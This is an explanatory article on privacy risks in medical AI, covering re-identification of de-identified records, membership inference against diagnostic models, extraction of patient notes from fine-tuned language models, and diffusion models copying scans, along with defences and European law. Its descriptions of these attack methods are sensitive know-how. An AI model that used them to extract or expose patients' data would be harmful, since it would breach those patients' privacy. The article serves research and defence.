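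Even a program that finds 97% of names would leave 30,000 in an archive that mentions patients' names a million times. Hospitals can make the missed names harder to recognize by replacing the names they find with realistic false ones. A reader who sees "Mrs Keller" then can't tell whether the name is real or invented. This method doesn't hide an unusual life story, though, and stricter redaction may delete medical facts, as when a program that removes every surname turns "Parkinson's disease" into "disease".

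### Are real attacks too rare to matter?

Researchers carried out most known re-identifications of medical data to test whether it was possible. Supporters of open data therefore argue that tight restrictions sacrifice a lot for a small gain in privacy. *Global healthcare fairness* argues for sharing more data because varied public datasets make medical models more accurate for more kinds of patients. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) uses the word "pseudoreidentification" for matching a unique pattern, such as the vessels in a retina, without learning whose it is.

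The main objection to the research is that it gives the attacker a matching source of names. The table shows what each attack needs.

| De-identified data | What the attacker also needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Record with birth date, sex and ZIP code | A named list with the same details, such as a voter register | More than half of Americans are unique |
| Head MRI | Photographs of named people | 97% to 98% matched |
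| Chest X-ray | A named X-ray of the same person | AUC of 0.994 |
| Redacted clinical notes | The hospital's patient database | 0.34% identified |
| Interviews without names | Web pages about the person | Up to 48% identified |

Named X-rays and retinal scans are not easy to find, unlike photographs and web pages. *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval* (2026), which presents a matching tool for eye clinics, calls an attack with such a tool "highly unlikely" because databases that link retinal images to patients' identities are not accessible. This is a good argument about retinal scans today, but it would become weaker if hackers stole and published a large archive of named scans. Researchers could not then recall the datasets they had already made public.

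Some attackers can identify a record from what they already know about the patient, without matching it against another database. A former husband, for example, may already know the patient's name, her age and the month she had a cough. HHS gives the example of a researcher who recognises a relative from a complicated series of operations. Such cases would seldom come to light, since the person who looked has no reason to report it and the patient has no way to notice. The small number of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that curious relatives, employers and colleagues rarely identify records. It is stronger evidence that criminals rarely re-identify records in bulk, since they can get names and diagnoses together by breaking into a hospital's systems.

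The risk depends heavily on what a hospital releases and to whom. A table of birth years, sexes and common diagnoses is fairly safe to publish, but free-text notes, genomes and head scans that show faces are not, even if they meet the Safe Harbor standard. A hospital would do better to let approved researchers analyse those in a secure environment. Jiang and colleagues also recommend stricter access controls for riskier data, and want hospitals to tell patients that de-identification reduces the risk without guaranteeing anonymity. American regulators could, at little cost, require every recipient of de-identified records to agree by contract not to identify anyone. Hospitals could then enforce the contract against a company that tried, though it wouldn't stop a determined thief.

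## Can a diagnostic model reveal whose data trained it?

A membership inference attack tests whether a developer used a particular person's data to train a model. The attacker submits the person's record to the finished model, as any user could, and looks at how confident the answer is, without needing to see the training set. The attack works little better than guessing for most patients but is almost always right for a few.

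### How the test works

A diagnostic model typically returns a probability, such as a 78% chance of pneumonia. It tends to be slightly more confident about the records it trained on than about new ones.

A model's high confidence about an X-ray is weak evidence that it trained on that X-ray, because almost any good model will be confident when the image shows obvious pneumonia. The attacker has to estimate how confident a model would be about this particular X-ray with and without having trained on it. They can do this by training "reference models" on similar data, some with the X-ray and some without, and recording each one's confidence.

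The attacker then converts each probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because log-odds roughly follow a bell curve. The log-odds have an average of μ1 and a standard deviation of σ1 for the models that trained on the record, and μ0 and σ0 for the models that did not.

Suppose μ1 is 2, μ0 is 1 and both spreads are 0.5 for Anna's X-ray. A typical model is then 88% confident if it trained on her scan and 73% confident if it didn't. The developer's real model is 86% confident, which is a log-odds of about 1.8. That result is about 3.3 times as likely if the model trained on her scan than if it didn't. The attacker declares Anna a member if this ratio is above a chosen threshold.

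The AUC measures how well the test separates the two possibilities across all thresholds:

AUC = Φ((μ1 − μ0) / √(σ1² + σ0²))

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For Anna, the value is 1/√(0.25 + 0.25), or about 1.41, and the AUC is about 0.92. If someone picked one model trained on her scan and one that was not, the first would give the higher confidence score about 92% of the time.

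### When membership is sensitive

If an attacker learns that Anna's scan is among 200,000 chest X-rays from one hospital, they learn only that she once had an X-ray there. Being in the training set reveals much more when all the patients in it had the same disease. It can then be "a direct signal of sensitive medical data", the computer scientist Ben Glocker told Ntumba of Imperial College London. His example is a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. The blood test itself doesn't show that someone has cancer, but learning that their test was in the training set would, because every patient in it had cancer.

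*Drug response prediction for cancer patients*, a teaching example, describes a hypothetical former prime minister who is rumoured to have cancer. A local health board releases a model that it trained only on cancer patients' data, and someone who has some of the politician's data uses the model to confirm the rumour.

LORIS, a model available on a US government website, predicts how cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. In *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models*, Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues (2026) worked out the model's internal coefficients from the rounded answers on the website. They then tested which of six groups of patients had their data used to train it. The test gave a probability of 99% to the correct group of 964 patients, but also 81% to a group from the same original dataset whose data had not been used.

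They also trained their own models like LORIS and tried to detect whether the training data included a group of only 35 patients. When they averaged many versions of the model, as LORIS's developers had done, they were right 92% of the time from the predicted probabilities alone, compared with 50% for guessing.

These tests identify groups, not individuals, and the attacker must already have data on every candidate group. LORIS's developers had already published which group they used, so the attack revealed no secret. Such an attack would matter more if a model's developer had promised to keep the participation of a small clinic or a rare-disease study confidential.

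### Averages hide the most exposed patients

Researchers usually measure this risk by training one model, running the test on every record and reporting a single AUC. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) measured it for each patient in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, published in Nature in June. "Privacy that only works on average has little meaning," Moritz Knolle, who led the work, told Physics World in *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*.

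The study used seven datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of mammograms, skin images, retinal images, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. The smallest had 16,523 images and the largest had 418,007 records from 201,213 patients. For each dataset, the researchers trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. About 100 models had trained on any given patient's data and 100 had not, so the researchers could calculate an AUC for each record with the formula above. They gave each patient the highest AUC among their records, because an attacker needs to identify only one of Anna's X-rays as training data to know that her data is in the training set.

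Every dataset had a small number of highly exposed patients, and in some datasets their scores were close to 1.0. The AUC for all records together was still close to what guessing would give. For example, if 990 patients have a score of 0.50 and 10 have a score of 0.99, the average is about 0.505, but an attacker would be right about those 10 patients nearly every time. The overall AUC can hide exposed patients in the same way, although it isn't exactly an average of individual scores.

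Taking the highest score can favour patients with many records, since chance will push some of their scores up, but this effect is too small to explain scores near 1.0 in the mammography dataset. That dataset has about 18 images per patient. With 200 models, chance alone could raise an unexposed patient's highest score from 0.50 to about 0.57.

Poor training doesn't seem to explain them either. The researchers took steps to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns its training records so closely that it does worse on new ones. Their models' diagnostic performance was within a few percentage points of published results. However, they shrank most images to 64 by 64 pixels to save computing time, which left far less detail than a hospital would use.

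The researchers also attacked two chest X-ray models that anyone can download. They imitated an outsider with little money, one ready-made reference model and an ordinary computer. The attack's AUC was 0.61 against the model trained on X-rays from Stanford and 0.65 against the one trained on X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston.

These two figures may overstate how well the attack identifies training data, because the researchers used X-rays from the other hospital as the examples that a model had not trained on. A model may be more confident about images from the hospital that supplied its training data, even for patients who were not in that data, so the attack may partly have detected where the X-ray came from. The researchers reply that a real attacker would face similar differences between datasets. That is true, but detecting the hospital does not show that the patient's data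 was in the training set.

### Larger models, smaller groups

The number of exposed patients rose sharply with more powerful models. The table shows the share of patients in the skin-image dataset with a score of at least 0.95.

| Model | Image size in pixels | Share of patients with a score of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-2 | 64 × 64 | None |
| WRN-40-4 | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| ViT-B/16 | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
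| ViT-B/16 | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 |

Model size is only part of the explanation. The share of patients exposed by ViT-B/16, which appears twice in the table, rose a hundredfold when the researchers gave it more detailed images. The dataset is also unusual. Its pictures come from public dermatology atlases, and because it doesn't identify patients, the researchers counted each picture as a different person. Risk also increased with model size on the much larger set of Stanford X-rays, but it was lower overall. The largest models diagnosed the X-rays less accurately than smaller ones, so a hospital would have had no reason to choose them.

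With the skin images, the model that exposed the most patients was also much better at diagnosis. Knolle and colleagues cite a possible explanation, a theory by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman. A model can learn what common moles look like from thousands of pictures, but if only one picture shows a rare disease, the model has to learn from that one. Memorising the picture helps the model diagnose the next patient with the disease, but it also exposes the patient in the picture.

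A hospital can't assume that a simple model is safe, though. In the experiments based on LORIS, logistic regression, which adds up a patient's weighted characteristics, revealed more about its training groups than small neural networks did.

Knolle's team then looked at whose records were in the most exposed 1%. In the emergency department data, records of patients on Medicaid, US public insurance for people with low incomes, appeared in that group 126% more often than their share of the dataset would predict. The excess was 31% for Black patients and 18% for patients with cancer. Most records from these groups were outside the most exposed 1%. A Medicaid patient's record had about a 2.3% chance of being in that 1%, compared with 1% for records in general.

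The differences were larger for mammograms. Images with findings suspicious for cancer appeared in the most exposed 1% nearly 13 times as often as expected. The researchers had trained these models only to estimate breast density and had never given them information about tumours.

The most over-represented groups usually made up less than a fifth of their dataset. But the link between group size and risk was only weak to moderate, so other factors must matter too. Breast density, for example, probably explains some of the racial differences in the mammography data. Models can infer race from an X-ray, but that is a separate issue from exposing an individual, as the title of *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a study of chest X-ray models, suggests.

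If small numbers are part of the cause, collecting more records from minorities should reduce their privacy risk and make their diagnoses more accurate. But the researchers worry that patients who get less accurate results and less privacy may become less willing to share their data, which would leave their group even smaller in the next training set.

### Missed diagnoses in returning patients

Memorisation could also harm patients even when nobody is attacking the model. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, published in September 2026, Knolle and colleagues studied patients who return to a hospital whose AI was trained on their old records. A person's heart recordings look similar from year to year, so a model that has memorised an old one may give an answer that fits the old diagnosis.

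Suppose a model is trained on three normal electrocardiograms from a patient named Anna, who later returns with a heart attack. The model may assign a lower probability to a heart attack than the same model would if trained without her data.

The researchers tested this with two sets of electrocardiograms, one of chest X-rays and one of emergency department records. They split patients' records by date, trained 200 models, each on the older records of a random half of the patients, and compared the models' predictions on later records. As a check, they divided the models into two groups at random and found no significant differences between those groups for any record.

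Training on a patient's old records changed later predictions only slightly on average, but a few moved by more than 70 percentage points. In the emergency department data, predictions changed significantly for 2.25% of later records when the model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, compared with 0.12% for a neural network and 0.04% for logistic regression. The effect became weaker and rarer over time, but in HEEDB, the collection of electrocardiograms from 1.8 million patients, it sometimes lasted more than 25 years.

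Where the researchers detected memorisation, models that had trained on a patient's old records were less sensitive to conditions that were new for that patient and more accurate when the patient's health had not changed. A hospital that tests an AI tool on its own returning patients could therefore overestimate how well the tool finds new disease, because most of those patients may have the same health as before.

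The study doesn't show how often this would harm patients in practice. The number of missed diagnoses was modest, even though the researchers split the records in a way that increased the number of new conditions. They also simulated the tool's use without a doctor, who might have caught the errors. But even a rare effect could matter in a national screening programme, because the same people return every few years and most of their earlier scans are normal.

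Doctors could read these patients' scans without AI, or use a model that never trained on their data, but de-identification makes this difficult because the clinic can't tell which of its patients are in the training data. A hospital that kept the list linking codes to names could check its own patients, but a clinic in another state that bought the model could not. If the developer shared a list of names with every buyer, it would reveal the identities that de-identification is meant to hide.

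A clinic could instead run a membership test on each returning patient. That would require a lot of computing, and any patient the test missed would remain unprotected. Excluding people also makes little sense for a model like Foresight, which was trained on records from almost everyone in England. Differential privacy, which limits how much a model can learn from any one person, would remove the need to exclude anyone.

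### Could an attacker do this in practice?

In a press release by Hellmich (2026) of the Technical University of Munich, the computer scientist Georg Kaissis explains that an attacker needs access to the model, data about the target, and computers that run models based on similar data. The data about the target is probably the hardest to get. Having it can also make the attack pointless, since a thief who has Anna's whole medical record already knows that she had tuberculosis. The attack is useful only if membership in the training data reveals something that the attacker's data does not, such as when the attacker has only a target's blood test and the model was trained on cancer patients.

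Tonekaboni and colleagues make a similar point about models trained on coded health records. They argue that a successful membership test doesn't by itself prove a privacy risk, and that such a test would be far more worrying if it worked with much less information about the person.

Knolle's team tried this in the Nature study. They cut the emergency department records from 64 details to 20, leaving the patient's age, sex, main complaints and vital signs on arrival. They also kept only one of the 12 leads in the electrocardiograms, which are separate views of the heart's electrical activity. The attack generally became less successful, but some patients still had high scores. This only partly answers the objection, because a colleague might know Anna's age and that she went to hospital with a cough, but probably not her blood pressure when she arrived.

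An attacker may also have data from the wrong date. *Revisiting Assumptions for Membership Inference on Summary Statistics* (Berrang, Ryan and Wooldridge, 2026) studied a related attack, which uses a health study's published averages to test whether someone took part. The attack worked well despite errors and missing values, but became much less accurate when the person's data came from a different time than the study. It also often gave false positives for people who had the same disease but hadn't taken part. The memorisation study suggests that time doesn't always protect patients whose data trained an AI model, because traces of an old record sometimes affect predictions on a new one.

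False alarms are a further problem for the attacker, because most people are not in any given training set. Suppose an attack correctly flags 7.3% of people in the training set and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. If half the people tested are in the training set, as in most experiments, 99% of the flags are correct. That share falls to 89% if one in ten is in the training set, and to 42% if one in a hundred is.

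Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) use this argument in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* to conclude that the threat is weak. They checked whether each of 13 well-known attacks worked against an accurate model that was not overfitted and needed only a reasonable amount of computation. They also required that, when one person in ten was in the training data, at least 95% of the people the attack identified as being in it actually were. None of the attacks met all of these conditions.

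They also describe a paradox. If a training set includes everyone in a population, membership is no secret. If it includes only some people, an attacker who knows a few facts about Anna can't be sure that a matching record is hers, so she can plausibly deny that it is.

This standard of proof is too strict for some of the harms that patients fear, because an insurer or employer may act on a suspicion. If someone already thought there was a 10% chance that Anna's data was in a cancer model's training set, the result in the earlier example would raise that to 27%, because it is 3.3 times as likely if her data was in the set. Anna might never learn that anyone had checked, so she might not get the chance to deny it.

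The later Nature study answers some of the criticism. It tested accurate models trained to avoid overfitting, and it included an attack that needs little compute. But these strengths come from different experiments. The near-perfect scores required 200 models trained on the same dataset, which the researchers used to learn how each record affects a model's confidence. We can't tell from the overall AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65 whether an outsider with one reference model could pick out the most exposed patients.

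An attack's results can also vary from one version of a model to the next. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) tested a leading attack on non-medical data such as traffic signs and shopping records. Standard measures against overfitting made the attack much weaker. When they retrained the models, the attack often flagged different records as certain to have been in the training data, although its ranking of records by risk was more stable.

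There seems to be no publicly known case of someone using membership inference against a real patient. The example in Hellmich's press release, an insurer that charges a cancer survivor more, is hypothetical. An insurer allowed to ask about past cancer also has easier ways to find out. Still, an attack can require only one query to the hospital's model. That query would look like ordinary use, so neither the hospital nor the patient would be likely to notice the attack.

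The law gives developers only general instructions. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) concludes that under the GDPR a company that provides a model is a controller and must reduce the risk of membership inference, which the EU's AI Act doesn't explicitly mention. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) links the GDPR's "reasonably likely" standard for identifying a person to the number of members an attack finds while almost never flagging anyone wrongly. Knolle and colleagues argue that even this measure can hide the risk to individuals if developers calculate it across all records.

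Regulators could ask developers to report the risk for each patient before releasing a model. This is practical for small models, since Knolle's team estimates that all the experiments in the Nature study would take about 900 hours on one graphics processor. Training 200 copies of a large foundation model would take far too much computing, so developers would need an approximation that requires less.

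Hospitals can also limit who uses a model and how much it reveals. When the averaged models in the LORIS experiments returned only a yes or no instead of a probability, the accuracy of the attack on the group of 35 patients fell from 92% to 51%, close to guessing. But attacks that tried to identify all six groups still got about 91% of their answers right. Doctors would also lose the probability, which helps them judge how much to trust the answer.

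## Can a generative model reproduce a patient's record or scan?

A generative model returns text, medical codes or images that can contain parts of real patients' records, whereas an attacker using a diagnostic model has to infer something about the training data from a score. In experiments, language models trained on identifiable notes have reproduced names, dates and diagnoses, and image generators have produced near-copies of scans. Models trained on coded records have leaked much less so far.

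### How a language model stores a note

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training software gives the model the start of a passage, compares its prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable. The penalty for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The penalty is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 6.9 when p is 0.001.

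The model can lower most of these penalties by learning general patterns. For example, "pain" is likely to follow "the patient denies chest" in anyone's notes. But no general pattern predicts that the woman a certain doctor saw on 3 May has HIV, so the model can lower that penalty only by storing the fact. Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues (2026) report in *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* that models memorise rare and unique sequences at much higher rates than common text, and that this can happen without overfitting.

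A model is more likely to memorise text that is repeated in its training data, and medical notes contain a lot of repetition. Doctors often copy text from a patient's last note into the new one, which is known as copying forward. If the same sentence about Anna's tuberculosis is copied forward until it appears in the notes for 12 visits, a model that goes through the notes three times processes it 36 times. Developers can delete exact duplicates before training, but doctors usually change a date or a few words. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that a near-duplicate can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and that the usual methods of removing duplicates leave near-duplicates in place.

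Researchers commonly count text as memorised if at least 30 tokens in a row, or roughly 20 words, match the training data. This is a demanding test for ordinary prose, because a model that gave each correct token a probability of 90% would produce all 30 only about 4% of the time. At 99%, it would do so about 74% of the time.

### Recall or sound prediction?

When a model correctly predicts that a patient has HIV, it may have memorized her record or inferred the diagnosis from other information. Tonekaboni and colleagues found possible examples of both when they tested a model of coded records. For a patient with a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, the model predicted HIV in over 30% of its attempts. Low counts are common in people with HIV, so a doctor might have suspected it too. The model also predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts for a 48-year-old with a history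 of falls who had left the emergency department soon after arriving. The researchers saw no relevant clue in that record and flagged the prediction as a possible leak, although some doctors would ask a middle-aged patient who keeps falling about alcohol.

A control group can show whether a model has memorized patients' records more reliably than a reader's judgement can. Researchers match the training patients by age, sex and similar details with patients whose records were not in its training data. If the model predicts diagnoses equally well for both groups, it is using medical knowledge. If it does better on the training patients, it has probably memorized something about them.

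Researchers can also test for memorisation by adding random information, called a canary, to the training data. For example, they might toss a coin to decide whether to attach the letter A or B to each patient's record. Medical knowledge cannot predict the letter, so a model that gives the right one more than half the time must have memorised some of the letters.

### What appointment details can bring back

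In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) used the first method on a language model. They further trained Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model with 9 billion parameters, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of small family practices across the United States. The notes still contained names and dates, and an ethics board had waived the requirement for patient consent.

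The researchers gave the model some facts about a patient and had it write a clinical note. They searched the patient's real notes for matching passages and used another model, GPT-5, to judge whether the output disclosed any of six sensitive diagnoses. For each diagnosis, they tested 200 patients from the training set and 200 matched patients from outside it. About half of the patients had the diagnosis. The table gives the AUC for training patients.

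| What the attacker knows | Abortion | HIV | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts, such as age, sex and occupation | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Public facts and name | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Public facts, name and some medications | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Appointment details | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Appointment details and reason for the visit | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.52 |

Public facts were of little use to the attacker. But when the prompt contained appointment details (the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the latest visit, the doctor's name and the location of the practice), 95.9% of the outputs contained verbatim text from the patient's notes. The text came from an average of 2.81 different notes, although the prompt described only one visit. A violent partner who finds an appointment reminder could have all the details in the prompt.

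A comparison with matched patients outside the training set shows that the model was recalling the diagnoses. When the researchers gave it these patients' appointment details, its AUC was 0.29 lower for abortion and 0.32 lower for HIV, where it performed at chance.

The 95.9% figure overstates the leak, because much of the matching text was harmless. Templates, such as section headings and standard lists of symptoms the patient does not have, made up 36% of the matched tokens, and 45% of the matching passages appeared in more than one patient's notes. Among the passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% occurred in several of that patient's notes, which suggests that copying text from one note to the next helped the model memorise them.

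Ronaghi and colleagues calculated the AUCs only from outputs that mentioned the diagnosis. On average across the prompts, only about a third of outputs mentioned abortion or HIV, so an attacker would often get no answer. Every HIV disclosure the model made from appointment details was correct, but nearly half of the tested patients had HIV, compared with 0.9% of the patients in the training set. Someone who tried the attack on everybody would probably get some false alarms.

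The experiment was also close to a worst case in other ways. Every training patient had at least one of the six diagnoses, nobody had removed the names, and the model had none of the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. That training might make the model less likely to quote notes at length, or more willing to answer a direct question about a patient.

### Identifiers in hospital notes

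An attacker who already has part of a patient's note can get more of it from a model trained on that note. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), published in Nature Communications in June 2026, Li, Qian and colleagues trained language models on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health to suggest diagnoses. One model's first suggestion was right 48.6% of the time before the training and 54.8% afterwards.

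The researchers then gave that model the beginnings of the training notes and let it continue. Its 10,000 outputs contained 3,192 identifiers from the real records, of which 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were locations. The names may not all be patients' names, since the paper's made-up example is a doctor who signed a report. The researchers also read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original notes and found 98 other sensitive details, including histories of drug and alcohol abuse, and 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed. Twenty-three of those 30 were the patient's gender, which is not on HIPAA's list of identifiers.

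Stopping training before a model overfits does not necessarily prevent it from reproducing patients' notes. Li and colleagues followed one model through ten passes over the data. Memorisation had already increased substantially by the third or fourth pass, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. At that point, 7.53% of outputs contained a match of 30 tokens, and by the tenth pass the share was 11.61%. Stopping before the seventh pass would have meant giving up some accuracy.

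Further training on a different task may not remove what a model has stored. After Li and colleagues trained a medical model on exam questions, up to 87% of the passages it had memorised were ones the earlier version had also memorised. The 87% figure is for published clinical guidelines, where remembering the exact text can be helpful. For summaries of medical articles, the overlap was 50% to 76%. The researchers did not run this test on patients' notes.

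### Weaker leaks from coded records

Models of coded records, such as Foresight, have no names or sentences to repeat. Tonekaboni and colleagues designed six tests for such models and tried them on EHRMamba2, which was trained on MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified hospital records.

Two of the tests examine what the model generates, measuring how closely it can recreate a patient's history and whether it produces a sensitive diagnosis that the prompt left out. When the researchers gave the model only a patient's age, the AUC for sensitive diagnoses was between 0.55 and 0.62, depending on the type of diagnosis. When they gave it the first 50 codes of the record, the AUC was between 0.72 and 0.75. This improvement is not evidence of recall, because a longer history would also help a doctor predict the diagnosis, and the test had no matched group of patients from outside the training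 data. The histories that the model recreated most closely consisted mainly of routine laboratory tests with normal results.

In two other tests, the researchers examined embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to summarise a record. They could not reliably extract sensitive diagnoses from the embeddings or use them to tell patients in the training data from others.

The fifth test takes a suspicious prediction and changes the patient's age. If the model predicts hepatitis C for a man of 52 but not for men of 51 and 53 with the same history, it has probably memorized one man's record. If it had learned a sound medical pattern, we'd expect the prediction to change gradually with age, and the researchers' examples look more like this.

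The last test looks for small groups at greater risk, such as patients with a diagnosis that occurs only once in the data. It flagged two diagnoses, sedative dependence and a mild manic episode. But the prompts included the codes for both diagnoses, and each code already points to substance abuse or mental illness, so the result required little, if any, memorization of the patient's record.

In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) added the missing controls. They trained a small model on the coded records of 228,508 patients from the same database and held out other patients for comparison. When predicting the next 100 codes in a patient's history, the model did only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better for training patients than for held-out patients, and only when it had at least 320 earlier codes.

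They also tried to extract depression diagnoses from the model. For each of 300 training patients with that diagnosis, they prompted it with the shortest opening sequence of the patient's record that no one else in the training set shared. The most accurate version of the model produced the diagnosis in 16.4% of its attempts for these patients and in 16.8% for 300 patients who were not in the training set. An opening sequence that identified a patient was therefore not sufficient to recover her diagnosis.

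Finally, they trained a second model on patient records that each ended with a random A or B. The AUC for recovering the right letter rose from 0.512 early in training to 0.549 for patients in the training set, but stayed at chance for other patients. The model had stored something about its patients, but too weakly to help an attacker much. To check that the method could detect strong memorisation, the researchers also overfitted a model on only 1,000 patients, and the method recovered almost every letter.

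### Why notes leaked more than codes

Names probably explain part of the difference. A name and date of birth appear together only in one patient's notes, so they act like a label for everything the model stored about her. A sequence of codes can also be unique, but each code appears in thousands of other records, so it leads the model towards common histories.

Free text is also more distinctive than codes, and clinicians repeat it when they copy old notes into new ones. A hospital may record an abortion once, as a code, while a family doctor may mention it in the history section of every note for years.

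The number of passes over the data cannot explain the gap, since it would predict a gap in the opposite direction. Ronaghi's model went through the notes three times, while the best version of Stibbe and colleagues' model had processed enough data for roughly 500 passes, assuming every training batch was full. But Stibbe's model had only 49.5 million parameters for 290 million tokens, while Ronaghi's had 9 billion for about 1 billion tokens. Ronaghi's model therefore had about 50 times as many parameters per token, which gave it far more capacity to store details of individual patients.

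The choice of diagnosis may also matter. Stibbe and colleagues looked for depression, which about 12% of their patients had. Ronaghi's model also did badly on depression, with an AUC of 0.58 from appointment details, but it did well on abortion and HIV. A search for HIV in the coded model might have turned out differently. A few patients can also be exposed even when the average result is close to chance, as in Knolle's study of diagnostic models.

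To separate these causes, researchers could train models on the same patients' notes, with and without names, and on their codes. Until someone does this, it is premature to conclude that training on codes makes a model safe. Later versions of Foresight may also be much larger and include doctors' notes.

### How image generators copy scans

Most recent image generators are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to a scan and the model learns to remove it. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. When a model has been trained on many different chests, a blurred shape could become any of them, and the result combines features of several. But if it was trained repeatedly on a small number of scans, the easiest way to remove the noise is to restore one of those scans.

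In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They trained diffusion models on four collections of scans and had each model generate as many images as it had trained on. The table gives the results for the type of model that made the best images.

| Collection | Scans used for training | Training scans copied | Generated images that were copies |
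|---|---|---|---|
| CT of the heart's arteries | 242 | 40.5% | 83.1% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 48.2% | 87.4% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 30.8% | 51.0% |
| X-ray | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% |

The last column is higher because a model can generate the same copy many times. Across all their models, the researchers counted 37.2% of training scans as memorised and 68.7% of generated images as copies.

These rates depend on what counts as a copy. Software that compares images pixel by pixel would miss a copy that the model had rotated slightly. Dar and colleagues therefore trained a second network to turn each scan into a short list of numbers, so that flipped, rotated or brighter versions of the same scan had similar lists. They then found the generated image closest to each training scan. To set the threshold for a copy, they compared the training scans with real scans that the generator had not used, and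 chose a level of similarity that only 5% of the training scans exceeded.

The method therefore raises some false alarms, although copying was still clearly common. In a test on X-rays that were not used to train the generator, it wrongly flagged 5.9% as copies. Two experts checked 50 X-ray images that the method had flagged as copies, and each rejected six. They judged most of the others to be copies with small differences, such as a missing blood vessel. One expert considered only six to be exact copies, and the other 13. Of 25 heart scans, one considered 16 to be exact copies and the other 22.

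Developers can reduce this copying. When Dar's team randomly flipped and rotated the X-rays during training, the share of training scans copied fell from 32.6% to 5.6%, which is no higher than the rate of false alarms. The same method helped much less with the heart scans, reducing the share only from 40.5% to 36.0%. Larger collections also lowered the percentage memorised, and so the risk to each patient, as *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images* (2023) had found with brain scans, but more patients were exposed in total. With the same number of passes over the data, a model trained on 5,000 X-rays memorised about 2,700 of them, and one trained on 20,000 memorised about 3,500.

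An older kind of generator, in which one network is trained to make images and a second to tell them from real ones, produced no true copies of the X-rays, but its images were slightly worse than the diffusion model's. The older networks could not make realistic three-dimensional scans, so their low copying rates on those scans are weak evidence that they protect privacy.

The type of scan matters too. In *RELICT-NI*, a study of generated brain images, people who compared the images by eye classified 90% of the CT scans as replicas but only 10% of the MRI scans of blood vessels. Software that compared whole images worked well for the CT scans. For the vessel scans, tracing the vessels first and comparing their branching worked better, because a model can copy a patient's arteries without copying the rest of the image.

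Some generators make an image from a written description, and these can memorise which scan goes with which caption. Khosravi, Purkayastha and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis*, attribute copying to duplicate images or captions in the training data. Dutt (2025), in *The Devil is in the Prompts*, studied generators trained on MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays with their reports. The descriptions that led to the most memorisation contained the markers that hospital staff or software had put in place of private details. De-identification had protected the patients' names but also made their X-rays easier to reproduce. Existing methods for preventing copying when a user requests an image did not solve the problem.

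A copied X-ray does not come with a name, so an attacker needs something to match it with. *CheXGenBench* (2025) measures the re-identification risk with the type of network that Packhäuser and colleagues built to recognise two X-rays of the same person. It counts a generated image as re-identified if the network matches it to any training image. This can overstate the risk in a large collection because, as in a face search, comparing against more images produces more chance matches.

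Copying is most serious when a hospital publishes generated scans, believing they show no real patient. The hospital might then release a real patient's scan without her consent or any control over who downloads it, and a head scan could show her face. Publishing the generator carries a similar risk, since anyone can run it until it produces a copy.

### Is a trained model personal data?

If a model can reproduce Anna's notes, European law may treat the model itself as personal data. The main guidance is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The board brings together the EU's data protection regulators and wrote the opinion at the Irish regulator's request. Varytimidou's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* quotes the opinion's central finding that models trained on personal data "cannot,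 in all cases, be considered anonymous".

Regulators have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model whose purpose is to provide information about people in its training data contains personal data. According to *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), a guide from the French regulator CNIL, any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it passes two tests. It must be highly unlikely that anyone could identify people in the training data from the model's parameters or extract their personal data by querying it. Both tests cover the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

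The opinion leaves special category data, which includes health data, outside its scope, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. The two tests still apply to medical models in principle, since health data is personal data, but the opinion doesn't explain how the stricter rules for health data affect a model that contains it.

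CNIL's more practical guide lists warning signs that a model has stored personal data. Many of them were present in the experiments on notes: names and exact dates in the training data, rare cases, duplicates, a large number of parameters for the amount of data, and a model that generates text. A developer who finds such signs will usually have to attack its own model and document the results. If the model passes, the GDPR does not apply to it. Otherwise, the developer and any hospital that uses the model need a legal ground for using it, must inform the people concerned, and must let them exercise their rights. Anna could then ask for her data to be erased, which is hard to do when it is spread over billions of parameters.

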